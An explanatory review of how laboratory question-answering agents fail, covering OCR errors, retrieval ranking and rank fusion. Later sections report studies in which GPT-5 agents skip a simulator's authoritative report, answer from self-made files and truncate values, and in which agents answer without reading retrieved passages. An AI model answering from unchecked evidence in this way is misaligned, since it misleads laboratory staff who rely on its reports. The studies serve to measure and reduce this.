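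PureDocBench scores mostly by similarity, so its examples are more informative here than its averages:

- A pressure changed by six orders of magnitude.
- FD-RL, a small specialist model, read the thickness notation "δ3-δ50" as "53-550".
- A conversion of a laboratory document left out the list of apparatus in the sidebar but kept the main text.
- A formula gained a minus sign inside an exponential.
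- A software timeout of 30,000 milliseconds became 300,000.
- GLM-OCR changed a total from USD 426,370 to USD 420,370 but kept the correct amount in words next to it.

Image quality doesn't fully predict these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread a growth figure of +11% as 112% on a digitally degraded page, but read it correctly on both the clean page and the photograph or screenshot. Rejecting blurry scans would therefore reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

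### How conversion errors reach the answer

In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how these errors affect a question-answering system. Their test, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 8,561 page images from manuals, textbooks, academic papers and other documents. Expert annotators corrected a reference transcription of every page. The researchers then used the same search methods and language models to answer the questions from the reference text and from the output of several OCR systems.

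Answers based on the reference text scored 36.1 out of 100 on a measure of how many words they shared with the correct short answer. Answers based on text from the best OCR system, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 31.1, which is 14% lower. In a separate experiment, the researchers used text with increasing numbers of recognition errors. The most severe level cut the performance of most search methods and models by nearly half. Differences in formatting reduced performance much less.

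A converter's similarity score was also a poor guide to its usefulness. MinerU's text was closer to the reference than Marker's (edits amounting to 24% of the text, against 28%), but searches of Marker's text recovered more of the evidence (a score of 56.6, against 50.1).

The main results come from two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, and from old OCR systems, so the loss is probably smaller today. A stronger model might notice that 105 cells is an implausible count for a flask and suspect that the source said 10⁵. It couldn't catch an error in the concentration of a kanamycin stock this way, because several concentrations are normal.

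### Tests for converted text

Several simple programs can check the text before it enters the index. Some compare it with the characters stored in the PDF, called the text layer, but a plain scan has no text layer.

| Test | Error it catches | Error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for encoding debris | 50 Âµg/mL | µg changed to mg |
| Check that a concentration has a suitable unit | 50 mL entered as a concentration | mg/L changed to g/L |
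| Allow only 10–50 mg/mL for a kanamycin stock | 50 changed to 5 | 50 changed to 30 |
| Recalculate the totals in a table | one changed digit | two swapped row labels |
| Compare the list of numbers with the text layer | an invented or missing number | two numbers that have traded places |
| Count "not", "no" and "never" in the text and the text layer | a dropped "not" | a "not" that has moved to another sentence |

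The range check can miss a single wrong digit. If 50 mg/mL becomes 30 mg/mL, the agent calculates 0.42 mL of stock instead of 0.25 mL, and the medium ends up at about 83 µg/mL instead of 50. Narrower limits would catch this error, but they would also reject legitimate stocks. When a page gives the same fact twice, comparing the two is better, as with GLM-OCR's total in figures and words. Similarly, if a notebook entry gives the mass of powder, the volume of water and the concentration, the agent can check the concentration against the other two.

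Some identifiers contain a check digit, which a program can recalculate from the others. CAS numbers, which identify chemicals, work this way. Kanamycin sulfate is 25389-94-0, and the final 0 is the check digit. To verify it:

1. Take the other digits from right to left: 4, 9, 9, 8, 3, 5, 2.
2. Multiply them by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.
3. Add the results: 4 + 18 + 27 + 32 + 15 + 30 + 14 = 140.
4. Compare the last digit of the sum, 0, with the check digit.

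The last digit of a CAS Registry Number is a check digit, which catches some OCR errors but not all. The test multiplies each of the other digits by its position, counting from the right, and adds the results. The last digit of the sum should match the check digit. For 25389-94-0, the sum is 140, so the number passes. If OCR reads the 3 as an 8, the number becomes 25889-94-0 and the sum is 165, so the test catches the error. If OCR reads the 8 as a 3, the number becomes 25339-94-0 and the sum is 120, so the wrong number passes. Looking the number up in a chemical database and comparing the name with the one on the page would help. Stock concentrations and lot numbers often have no check digit.

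The most direct test is to compare the text with the page image. A person can do this for a few critical values. A vision-language model can do it for many pages, but then the test is no longer deterministic and the model makes errors of its own. *DOCR-Inspector* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the team behind OHRBench, studied this approach. Models were shown 882 pieces of converted documents next to the original images and asked which of 28 error types each contained. The paper's specially trained model identified 81% of the error types in text, 74% in equations and 63% in tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model of that time, identified 47%, 53% and 44%. Only 39 of the 448 text pieces were free of errors, so the test is a poor measure of false alarms on text that is mostly correct.

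A newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had trouble judging which errors were more severe. Doulcet and colleagues showed it a page with two conversions and asked it to pick the better one. It usually preferred a correct conversion to a faulty one, but when both contained errors, it picked the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. The researchers used a published prompt and asked for each judgment only once, so results may improve with a better prompt or a larger model.

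### Messages between programs

Correct text can still go wrong when the agent's programs exchange messages about it. To use a calculator, for example, the model writes a tool call, usually in JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a name:

`{"tool": "dilution", "stock_mg_per_mL": 50, "target_ug_per_mL": 50, "final_volume_mL": 250}`

If the model omits the closing bracket from its request to the calculator, or writes "stock" for "stock_mg_per_mL", the calculator can't use the request. The same happens if the model reaches its output limit halfway through the request. These failures are easy to handle if the receiving program stops and reports them, but a program that carries on without the missing part can do more damage.

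Sainju and colleagues describe five software incidents in APS-RAG, the system at Argonne:

- **Repeated gateway errors.** Requests through the gateway to the language models kept failing with error 502, and the software kept retrying. A migration of the gateway ended this.
- **A changed response format.** A chat service returned its reply as a bare string, without the structure that the software expected around it. This silently disrupted the planner, the component that breaks a question into steps and decides what to search.
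- **Missing acronym expansion.** A bug in a file path, an import or a changed programming interface silently switched off the component that expands acronyms.
- **Unnecessary searches.** The system scores each draft answer and searches again if the score is too low. It was scoring the draft after formatting, which triggered extra rounds. Scoring the raw draft fixed the problem.
- **False counts of skipped tools.** The software that tracks skipped tool calls produced false positives because of a marker value from the planner.

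A small change in format can disable a component. Suppose the software expects a search plan in the form `{"response": "Search the logbook for..."}` but receives only the bare string `"Search the logbook for..."`. The text is intact, but code that looks for a field named "response" won't find one. If the code then treats the plan as empty, the system can still search with the original question and write a fluent answer with citations. Staff would see a somewhat worse answer and have no reason to suspect a software fault.

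The usual test for such messages is a schema, a formal list of the fields a message must contain and the type of each value. A schema that required an object with a "response" field would have rejected the bare string. APS-RAG's schema for indexed passages requires eight fields, including text, title, date and collection. The text can't be empty, and most collections allow no extra fields. But this schema would accept "Kanamycin stock, 5 mg/mL" as well as the correct "50 mg/mL", because both are non-empty text.

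Units can also be confused in tool calls. If the final volume should be 0.25 liters and the model enters 0.25 in a field that expects milliliters, the schema accepts the value because it is a number. The calculator then returns 0.25 µL of stock, a thousandth of the right volume. A range check on the request would catch this error, and so might a protocol validator, which checks a whole procedure before a robot runs it.

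Schemas also can't detect a component that has stopped working if the messages still have the right form. Without acronym expansion, a search for "BPM" is still valid, but it may miss entries that say "beam position monitor". To catch such failures, the laboratory could run a fixed set of test questions after every software update, including one that uses only the acronym and requires an entry that uses only the full name. Sainju and colleagues found or confirmed all five of their incidents with a tool that measures response times, and their test suite now checks for recurrences. Timing tests are well suited to detecting retries and extra searches, but they are less likely to reveal that acronym expansion has failed, since a search without it may take just as long.

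### Garbling in the model's own output

A language model can also garble text that reached it intact. It may repeat a passage, stop too early, mix alphabets, or write something that the next program can't read. Vision-language models that transcribe pages provide clear examples, because their output can be compared with the original. In PureDocBench, GLM-OCR wrote out an address block twice and changed the postcode from 65926 to 65262 in both copies. Another model stopped in the middle of a mathematical proof and omitted the next section, which it had transcribed from the clean version of the page.

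A program can find repetition by looking for identical lines, but it shouldn't delete them automatically. A protocol may intentionally list the step "wash with 1 mL of buffer" three times, and deleting two of the washes would change the experiment. If an address appears twice with the same wrong postcode, comparing the two copies won't reveal the error.

Most model services report whether the model finished or reached its length limit, and the software should check this before it shows or stores an answer. This check can catch an answer that ends early, but not a passage missing from the middle, like the omitted apparatus list. If the source is a numbered procedure, the software can also check that every step number appears in the answer.

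Mixed alphabets are hard to see because the Cyrillic letters "а", "е" and "о" look the same as the Latin ones. The word "kanamycin" with a Cyrillic "а" looks right but won't match a keyword search. ParseBench-2 classes this as a minor error because it doesn't affect human readers, but it could prevent an agent that depends on keyword search from finding the only relevant entry. Software can easily detect words that mix alphabets. The test needs an exception for "µ", which exists both as a Greek letter and as a separate micro sign, and it won't detect a "1" in place of an "l".

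Unreadable or useless replies can also harm the steps before the answer. APS-RAG once used a language model to score the relevance of retrieved passages. Sainju and colleagues report that this scorer frequently failed to produce usable results. On 12 of 19 test questions, its ranking scored below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure doesn't distinguish unreadable replies from bad rankings. Many model services can now force the output to follow a schema, which prevents most unreadable replies, but a model can still put a bad score in a valid field.

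The most useful test of a laboratory answer is probably to check every number and unit against the cited passage or the calculator's result. If the calculator returned 0.25 mL and the answer gives 0.25 µL, a program can spot the difference, but it also has to recognize equivalent forms. Sainju and colleagues checked whether APS-RAG's answers literally contained the reference answer or one of its listed variants. 32.7% did, while a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 69.4% as correct. Literal matching would have rejected more than half of the answers that the judge accepted.

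More tolerant matching can introduce new errors. Sainju and colleagues converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation before comparing, as is common in question-answering research. If a program applies these rules literally to measurements, 1.25 mL and 12.5 mL both become "125 ml", and a minus sign disappears. MPa and mPa, which differ by a factor of a billion, both become "mpa". A laboratory should convert each quantity to a number and a standard unit before comparing, so that 0.25 mL matches only equal volumes, such as 250 µL.

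## How retrieval misses the right passage

The current kanamycin concentration can be in the index, correctly converted, and still never reach the model, because search systems pass on only the highest-ranked passages, sometimes four or five out of many thousands. If the right passage ranks tenth, the model has to answer without it.

### Splitting records into passages

A program that cuts text at a fixed length can separate "add 0.25 mL" from the name of the stock to use. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of chemistry documents, compares this method with four others. One cuts the text at natural breaks where possible, one follows the document's sections, and two split it where the topic changes and then apply a size limit.

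Short passages allow precise matches but lose context, while long ones mix several subjects. Argonne's APS-RAG searches short passages and then gives the model the full record or section they came from. Sainju and colleagues also overlap neighboring passages by 200 characters and start each one with its file identifier, title and date. With such a header, a note that reads only "new batch, 50 mg/mL" would keep its page title, which mentions kanamycin.

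The best passage length depends on the search method. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of searching software code, vector search beat keyword search when both used the same short passages, but no embedding model kept a significant lead once keyword search could use passages ten times as long, or whole files. A laboratory that compares the two methods at a single passage length could therefore pick the wrong one.

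### Keyword search

Most keyword search in these systems uses a formula called BM25. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) gives the standard version, which adds up a score for each word *t* in the question:

score = Σₜ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and IDF is larger for rarer words. The setting *k*₁ limits the benefit of repeating a word, and *b* controls the penalty for long passages.

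Suppose BM25 searches 10,000 passages for "kanamycin stock", and 20 passages contain "kanamycin" while 2,000 contain "stock". BM25 weights each word by its inverse document frequency, commonly defined as IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain the word. The weights are 6.19 for "kanamycin" and 1.61 for "stock", so a passage of average length that contains each word once scores 7.80. If *k*₁ = 0.9, three occurrences of "kanamycin" in such a passage contribute 9.05 in total, rather than 18.57. An entry that reads "Kan aliquots, 50 mg/mL" scores zero because it contains neither word.

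BM25 finds exact names well but is poor at finding paraphrases. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives the example of "beam-induced background" and "backgrounds from muon decays", which BM25 can't match even though they refer to the same subject. According to *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), BM25 ranked a correct passage first for only 22.7% of the questions in QASPER, a dataset of questions that people wrote about scientific papers.

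### Vector search

Vector search can match "Kan aliquots" to "kanamycin stock" because it compares embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each embedding as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

An embedding compresses a whole passage, so small differences between names can disappear. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes the result as plausible but wrong matches for serial numbers and rare names. The problem is worse when documents resemble each other. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (2026) gives the example of searching for the dimensions of "Bridge-A Pier-3" among drawings of several similar bridges, whose embeddings lie close together. Sainju and colleagues report that embeddings often fail to capture control-system names such as LTS:H1:CurrentAO, so APS-RAG also searches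 the same passages by keyword.

Here is how both methods can fail on ordinary laboratory questions:

| Question | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| What is the normal value of LTS:H1:CurrentAO? | Vector search returns a similar device | Keyword search |
| How strong is our kanamycin stock? | Keyword search misses "Kan aliquots" | Vector search or added synonyms |
| Has this BPM failed before? | Keyword search misses "beam position monitor" | Searching for both forms |
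| Why did we lose beam last week? | Neither method knows which dates to search | Converting "last week" to dates |
| What fixed this fault last time? | The repair entry doesn't mention the symptom | A second search or stored links |

An acronym can be expanded wrongly because it can have several meanings. "ALS" means the Advanced Light Source at Berkeley, but in a medical laboratory it means a disease. APS-RAG adds the full name to the search and keeps the acronym, so the original search term remains even if the expansion is wrong.

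APS-RAG also converts phrases such as "last week" to calendar dates and widens the date range if it finds no records. The wider range helps when staff misremember a date. But the answer should include that range, or staff could mistake a beam loss from last month for one from last week.

Answers spread over several entries are harder to retrieve because search ranks each passage separately against the question. A logbook entry about a lost beam may rank high, while the maintenance request that explains the loss ranks low because it mentions only a faulty power supply. An agent can read the first entry and search again with what it learned. APS-RAG can also search a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "caused by" and "resolved by". A language model extracts these links from the records, so the graph can't connect two entries if the model missed the link.

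### Combining the searches

Since the two methods fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the results. Weighted reciprocal-rank fusion gives passage *d* the score

RRF(d) = Σ w_c / (60 + r_c(d))

where *r_c*(*d*) is the passage's rank in search channel *c* and *w_c* is that channel's weight. The sum includes only the channels that found the passage.

Suppose somebody asks for the setting of a particular power supply. Passage A contains its exact name and ranks 1st by keyword and 12th by vector. Passage B is about a similar supply and ranks 3rd and 4th. With equal weights of 1:

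- A: 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303
- B: 1/63 + 1/64 = 0.0315

The wrong supply comes first. APS-RAG changes the weights according to the type of question. For questions about a specific value, keyword search gets 0.6, vector search 0.1 and the graph 0.3. If the graph finds neither passage:

- A: 0.6/61 + 0.1/72 = 0.01122
- B: 0.6/63 + 0.1/64 = 0.01109

Now A wins, but only narrowly, and other weights reverse the order again:

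| Weights | Keyword | Vector | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.0303 | 0.0315 | B |
| APS-RAG, specific value | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01122 | 0.01109 | A |
| APS-RAG, troubleshooting | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00745 | 0.00786 | B |
| Muon collider system | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01414 | 0.01565 | B |

If APS-RAG misclassified this question as a troubleshooting question, it would rank the wrong supply first. Sainju and colleagues chose the weights by hand from operating experience.

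When reciprocal rank fusion combines keyword and vector search results, a passage that vector search misses entirely can rank low even if it is the top keyword result. With equal weights and a rank constant of 60, that passage scores 1/61, or 0.0164, and every passage that ranks 61st or better in both lists scores higher. With weights of 0.6 for keyword search and 0.1 for vector search, a passage with the same rank in both lists has to rank 11th or better to beat it.

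In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) compared BM25 keyword search, vector search and several ways of combining them to measure how often combining does harm. They used seven public collections, including scientific claims and financial questions. Equal-weight rank fusion did worse than vector search alone on five collections, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. It did better on the two collections where keyword and vector search were about equally good.

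They also tested a weighted average of the scores, with 0.7 for vector search and 0.3 for keyword search. On average this beat vector search alone in every collection, but it gave a worse ranking for 8–21% of questions. This happened most often when only keyword search had a relevant document in its top ten results. In those cases, the combination ranked the relevant documents lower than keyword search did 87–95% of the time. Both scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a passage that vector search misses can get at most 0.3, below the 0.35 given to a passage with a vector score of 0.5 and no matching words.

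Such questions made up at most 7% of each collection, but they are probably more common at a facility where staff ask about devices by name. None of the seven collections was a logbook, and Chauhan and Agarwal measured rankings, not answers. Still, their results are a good reason to test each method on a laboratory's own questions before merging the methods.

A reranker can correct some of these errors. At Argonne, replacing it with a scorer that often failed removed many essential facts from the answers. But a reranker can't recover a passage outside its list of candidates, which at Argonne is the 50 best passages after merging. It can also introduce errors. Chauhan and Agarwal's reranker improved every search method on three collections and repaired 71–90% of the questions that score averaging had harmed. But it harmed other questions, and the total number harmed fell on only one collection.

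### When no documented procedure exists

Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, studied retrieval with the shipbuilder Fincantieri's manuals for a ship system. That system has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures. The researchers asked about each of 25 sets of symptoms in four ways, using either the manual's wording or more generic synonyms, with or without naming the right document. The retrieval system used only vector search and gave the four top-ranked passages to a small language model.

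| Wording | Right passage first | Right passage in top four | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manual's terms | 34% | 41% | 5 of 25 questions |
| Synonyms | 10% | 19% | 7 of 25 questions |

Synonyms cut the success of vector search by more than half in this study, even though vector search should handle them well. This is likely because the manuals contain many similar procedures, so a vague term such as "leak" fits several of them. Keyword search or a reranker might have helped, but the study tested neither.

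Rossi and colleagues then removed the correct procedures from the index while leaving the descriptions of the symptoms. They inspected the answers of Qwen, the best of their three models, by hand. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Question | Procedure in the index | Procedure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, document named | 8% | 52% |
| Synonyms, document named | 36% | 52% |
| Manual's terms, no document named | 36% | 68% |
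| Synonyms, no document named | 56% | 72% |

Some answers used a procedure for a different problem, some merged several procedures into one, and others gave only generic advice. The rest were at least partly right, because the model could adapt a similar procedure. Rossi and colleagues consider such adaptation promising for emergencies if an expert checks the result. In a laboratory it is also a hazard, because an adapted procedure looks much like a documented one. The study graded answers as complete, partial or wrong, and had no category for answers that said the manual had no procedure.

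BLEU, an automatic score, missed most of this problem because it measures shared wording, and two procedures can share most of their words but require replacing different parts. The score fell by less than 10% when the procedures were missing. The paper concludes from this that the model still suggested the correct procedure in the vast majority of cases, but the manual inspection contradicts that conclusion.

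The three models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and were much weaker than current ones. A stronger model would probably detect more often that a retrieved procedure is for the wrong component. The simplest safeguard is for the agent to report when it finds no matching procedure and to label any adapted one clearly.

### What retrieval adds on laboratory questions

*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) presents a system from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory that searches Europe PMC, a public database of life-science papers. It therefore tests the use of published literature, not a laboratory's own records. A language model writes up to seven keyword searches using different names for the same gene or disease, which handles many synonyms without a vector index. BM25 then ranks paragraphs from the papers, and the model selects useful sentences by their identifiers instead of retyping them, so it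 can't garble a number at this step.

The researchers tested it on four parts of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology in which "insufficient information" is always an option. Here are the percentages of all questions that each model answered correctly:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with retrieval | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
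| Database lookup | 20.0 | 17.7 | 37.5 | 36.2 | 74.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 27.3 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 60.0 |
| DNA and protein sequences | 40.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 63.8 | 78.9 |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 52.8 | 51.9 | 69.4 | 73.1 | 79.0 |
| Average | 35.2 | 35.3 | 50.5 | 54.6 | 73.2 |

The runs without retrieval used the full test, while the runs with retrieval used a public subset of about 80% of it, so differences of a point or two mean little. The cloning task has only 33 questions, and GPT-5.4's gain there amounts to one more correct answer.

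GPT-5.4's large gain on sequences came mostly from answering more questions. It answered 85.0% of them without retrieval and 98.8% with it. Correct answers rose by 11.3 points, but wrong answers also rose, from 32.5% to 35.0% of all sequence questions. GPT-4o, by contrast, declined more often with retrieval when averaged over the four tasks. Its wrong answers fell from 35.0% to 29.5%, while its correct answers stayed level. GPT-4o's change may be better for a laboratory, because declining to answer does less harm than giving a wrong protocol.

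When the search found nothing, the researchers removed the empty evidence section from the prompt, because it made the model more likely to decline, and let the model answer from memory. The results with retrieval therefore include a minority of answers that used no retrieved evidence. This is reasonable in a multiple-choice test, but in a laboratory the user needs to know that the search failed.

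When the system's filters reject every paper, another fallback returns the unfiltered candidates, so the answering model receives passages that the filters rejected as irrelevant. An agent that uses this service should be able to tell such a result from a normal one.

Models can be very inaccurate when they answer from memory. On 91 questions about details in the full text of papers, GPT-5.4 answered every question without retrieval and got 17.6% right. It got 70.3% right with web search and 78.9% with Librarian. Retrieval clearly helps with facts that appear only in particular documents, and a laboratory's own records contain many such facts.

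### Structured records

Scientific passages can look almost identical yet report different experiments. Two papers might report the same measurement on the same catalyst but in different electrolytes, and a search that ignores the conditions can return the wrong one.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured domain knowledge enables trustworthy materials science question-answering with large language models*, tried to prevent this by organizing the text before searching it. Language models sorted paragraphs by subject and synthesis method, then extracted the target material, precursors, solvent, additives and substrate. The resulting database covers 2,343 papers on water-splitting catalysts.

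The test had 202 questions, each describing details of one paper and asking for its DOI, a permanent identifier. The researchers compared ordinary vector search with a system that shortened the question to its essential conditions, combined keyword and vector search, and split up difficult questions if the first attempt failed. GPT-4o's accuracy was:

| Records | Ordinary vector search | Improved search |
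|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 21.3% | 47.0% |
| Structured database | 71.3% | 85.6% |

Organizing the records helped more than improving the search, though the best result required both. The test measures whether the system finds the right paper, but *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) points out that this isn't enough if the system misses the passage that supports the answer. In a separate test of 50 questions about numerical values, such as synthesis temperatures, Llama 3.3 70B used the structured database to answer 84.0% correctly.

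Accuracy fell as the collection grew. With Llama 3.3 70B, it was 92.1% when the database held only the 123 papers that contained answers, and 75.7% when it held all 2,343. Adding 5,000 papers about batteries lowered it only slightly, to 75.2%. Similar documents seem to cause most of the confusion, which is a concern for a lab notebook with hundreds of near-identical runs. A pilot on a small sample of records could therefore make the search look better than it will be in use.

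Searches of a structured database can still miss relevant values. Lee and colleagues did not standardize units, so a search for a value in millivolts can miss one in volts. Some papers give current per area and others current per gram, and converting between them requires knowing how much catalyst is on the electrode. The extraction step also introduces errors, and the wrong values look the same as correct ones in the database.

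### Questions for a database query

Some questions don't suit passage search. Sainju and colleagues give the example of counting the work requests in 2026 for kickers (fast magnets that deflect the beam). If there were 80 requests and the model received 50 passages, its count would be too low even if every passage was relevant. APS-RAG generates code to answer such questions and reads current machine values directly from the control system.

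The kanamycin question may belong here too. If the laboratory keeps an inventory with one current concentration for each bottle, the agent can look up the bottle instead of ranking old notebook entries against new ones.

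## How agents answer wrongly with the evidence at hand

An agent can find the right record and still answer wrongly. It may never open the record, miscopy a number from it, or claim more than the record supports. The most precise measurements of these errors come from work with a geochemistry simulator, because researchers could rerun each agent's calculation and check the result.

### Answering from the wrong file

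In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents access to PHREEQC, a program that calculates the chemistry of water solutions. Each of 158 multiple-choice questions described a set-up and asked for a result, such as the pH after a reaction. The agent had to write an input file, run the simulation and choose one of four options. For numerical questions, the wrong options typically differed from the right one only in the last digit, so an estimate could not identify the right answer. The researchers started with 200 questions, reran them all and dropped 42 defective ones.

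PHREEQC writes its results to a report that can exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the software pasted the report into the agent's context, cutting it to 100,000 characters if necessary. In the other, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents with line numbers, so that the agent could read selected parts. Many commercial agents now handle long outputs this way because the model has less text to process. Both conditions used the same simulator and the same limit of 24 steps.

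An agent could also have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a second file, which gives the same values as the report but with more digits. One question asked for the pH of pure water after a little sulfuric acid was added. The report gave 2.751, which was the correct option. GPT-5.1 had requested a second file, which gave 2.75065, and never opened the report. It chose 2.750, cutting off the last digits instead of rounding up. One agent wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750".

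The researchers call this evidence substitution: the agent leaves the tool's own report unopened and answers from output that it defined itself. Three GPT-5 models often did this when they got the table of contents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom did:

| Model | Runs that skipped the report | Wrong option chosen by cutting digits | Change in accuracy with the table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0% | 19 of 27 | −11.3 points |
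| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 26 of 35 | −7.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | 15 of 31 | +0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | 1 of 35 | −0.5 points |

The third column counts only runs in which the agent saw a number that rounds to the right option but truncates to a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost almost nothing (0.6 points), but the researchers lacked the logs to see which files it usually read.

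GPT-5.4 was the exception, because it skipped the report in about four runs out of ten but lost no accuracy overall. Its simulations happened to be right more often when it had the table of contents, which made up for the correct answers it lost by skipping the report. Its final score alone therefore hides the problem.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse with a table of contents and attributed this to their limited ability to navigate the report. The later study makes this explanation unlikely, because these models often didn't open the report at all. Of 30 lost answers that the researchers reviewed by hand, only one involved the wrong section of the report.

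A difference between pH 2.750 and 2.751 would hardly matter in the lab, but the multiple-choice options made it matter here, so the loss of accuracy is partly due to the test. In a version without options, GPT-5.4 skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions, but the extra digits did little harm because the grader allowed a small tolerance.

Agents made a worse error when their own files contained a different quantity from the one in the question. Some had requested the logarithm of a substance's activity (its effective concentration) and answered from that. Another agent, asked which mineral had dissolved the most, named talc because it mistook the final amount for the amount that had reacted. When the software pasted in the report from the same simulation, the agent saw the change in a separate column.

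A laboratory agent that keeps its own working files may also answer from one that is out of date. For example, if it saves a summary of the freezer inventory and answers from it a week later, the summary may still list the old kanamycin stock. The PHREEQC tests did not cover this problem, because both files came from the same simulation and agreed.

### Where the right number was lost

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could reconstruct what each agent had calculated. They rebuilt the input files from 5,773 runs and repeated all 11,007 simulator calls. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they then checked three stages:

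1. **Computed.** Did any of the agent's simulations print the correct value?
2. **Seen.** If so, did that value reach the agent, either in the pasted report or in a file that it read?
3. **Used.** If the agent saw the value, did it choose the correct option?

This audit needed no judge model. The researchers read 58 of the numerical runs by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 52. Most mismatches arose because the correct number also appeared in the output for a different step or solution.

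Multiplying the three rates gives the share of questions that an agent answered correctly with the right value in view. For GPT-5.2:

- report pasted in: 0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953 = 0.598
- table of contents: 0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824 = 0.467

The rest of GPT-5.2's accuracy comes from correct guesses. When no simulation matched an option, for example, the agent often picked the nearest option and was sometimes right. GPT-5.2's total accuracy was 67.7% with the pasted report and 58.0% with the table of contents. These totals include 21 questions without numerical answers, so subtracting the products from them doesn't give the exact share of correct guesses.

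The last stage changed the most. If its rate alone had fallen, the first product would have decreased to 0.650 × 0.966 × 0.824 = 0.517, and that decrease accounts for more than half of the actual drop.

GPT-5.2 failed more often by never computing the correct value, which happened in about 35% of its runs with the pasted report, than by evidence substitution. The researchers read eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures by hand, and in all eight it had also never computed the correct value. A person with eight years' experience of PHREEQC had similar trouble with the set-ups but handled it better, answering 60 of 75 questions correctly and 2 incorrectly. This person declined the other 13 because the simulation matched none of the options or information was missing, but the agents had no option to decline.

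A drawback of comparing whole runs is that the agents may have written different simulations in the two conditions. The researchers therefore stopped each of GPT-5.2's runs with the pasted report at its first successful simulation, which gave 131 starting points. They continued from each point three times with the report pasted in and three times with the table of contents. The agent could read files and answer but couldn't run the simulator again.

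Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval: 4.6 to 14.5). This is better evidence than the comparison of whole runs, in which GPT-5.2's loss wasn't statistically significant after correction for testing five models. On the 84 questions where the report definitely contained the right value, GPT-5.2 still answered fewer correctly with the table of contents (83.7%) than with the report pasted in (93.7%).

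### Naming the authoritative file

If the agents were simply bad at rounding, an instruction to round should help. Zhang and colleagues tried one that explained how to round and told the agent not to cut off digits. They compared it with an instruction that named the report as the authoritative source and told the agent not to answer from its own files. These are the results with the table of contents:

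| Instruction | GPT-5.2 skipped the report | GPT-5.2 used the right value after seeing it | GPT-5.1 skipped the report | GPT-5.1 used the right value after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 83.5% | 48.7% | 89.3% |
| Round correctly | 55.1% | 81.5% | 45.9% | 81.8% |
| Answer from the report | 0.0% | 98.8% | 1.6% | 99.2% |

Despite the rounding instruction, the two models still chose the truncated option in 31 of 44 cases where rounding mattered. Naming the file worked much better. GPT-5.2 returned to about the accuracy it had with the pasted report, and GPT-5.4 rose from 73.4% to 81.6%. GPT-5.1 gained about eight points but stayed about five below its score with the pasted report.

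Pasting in every report that fits within 100,000 characters, and using the table of contents only for longer ones, worked about as well for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With this method, nobody needs to know in advance which file is authoritative. But it may not be enough if the agent also reads its own file. In 12 runs, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 saw both the report's number and one with more digits that matched a wrong option when truncated, and they answered only 3 correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 of 33 such cases right.

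Truncation explains more of GPT-5.2's loss than of GPT-5.1's. If every truncated answer counts as correct, GPT-5.2's loss shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.8, and GPT-5.1's from 10.8 to 8.5. The instruction that worked also included an explanation of why the other files were risky, so the test doesn't show whether the file's name alone would have been enough. The GPT models ran at their default settings, and all of these models are older than the current ones.

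The equivalent for a laboratory is to state in the agent's instructions which source is authoritative for each kind of value, such as the freezer inventory for stock concentrations and the current SOP for incubation times. Logging the last file the agent read before answering would also help.

### Passages that agents leave unread

Agents also skip evidence when they have no second file to answer from. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. A search returned five short excerpts, and the agent could open the full passage behind each one. In three sets of 1,000 questions, GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting answered 215, 261 and 617 questions without opening any passage.

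Roh and Han then changed the software to reject any answer the agent gave before opening a passage, and to return an instruction to read one. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points on the questions where the agent had skipped reading, and by 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 points across all questions. An instruction in the prompt also reduced skipping, but it didn't raise accuracy as much.

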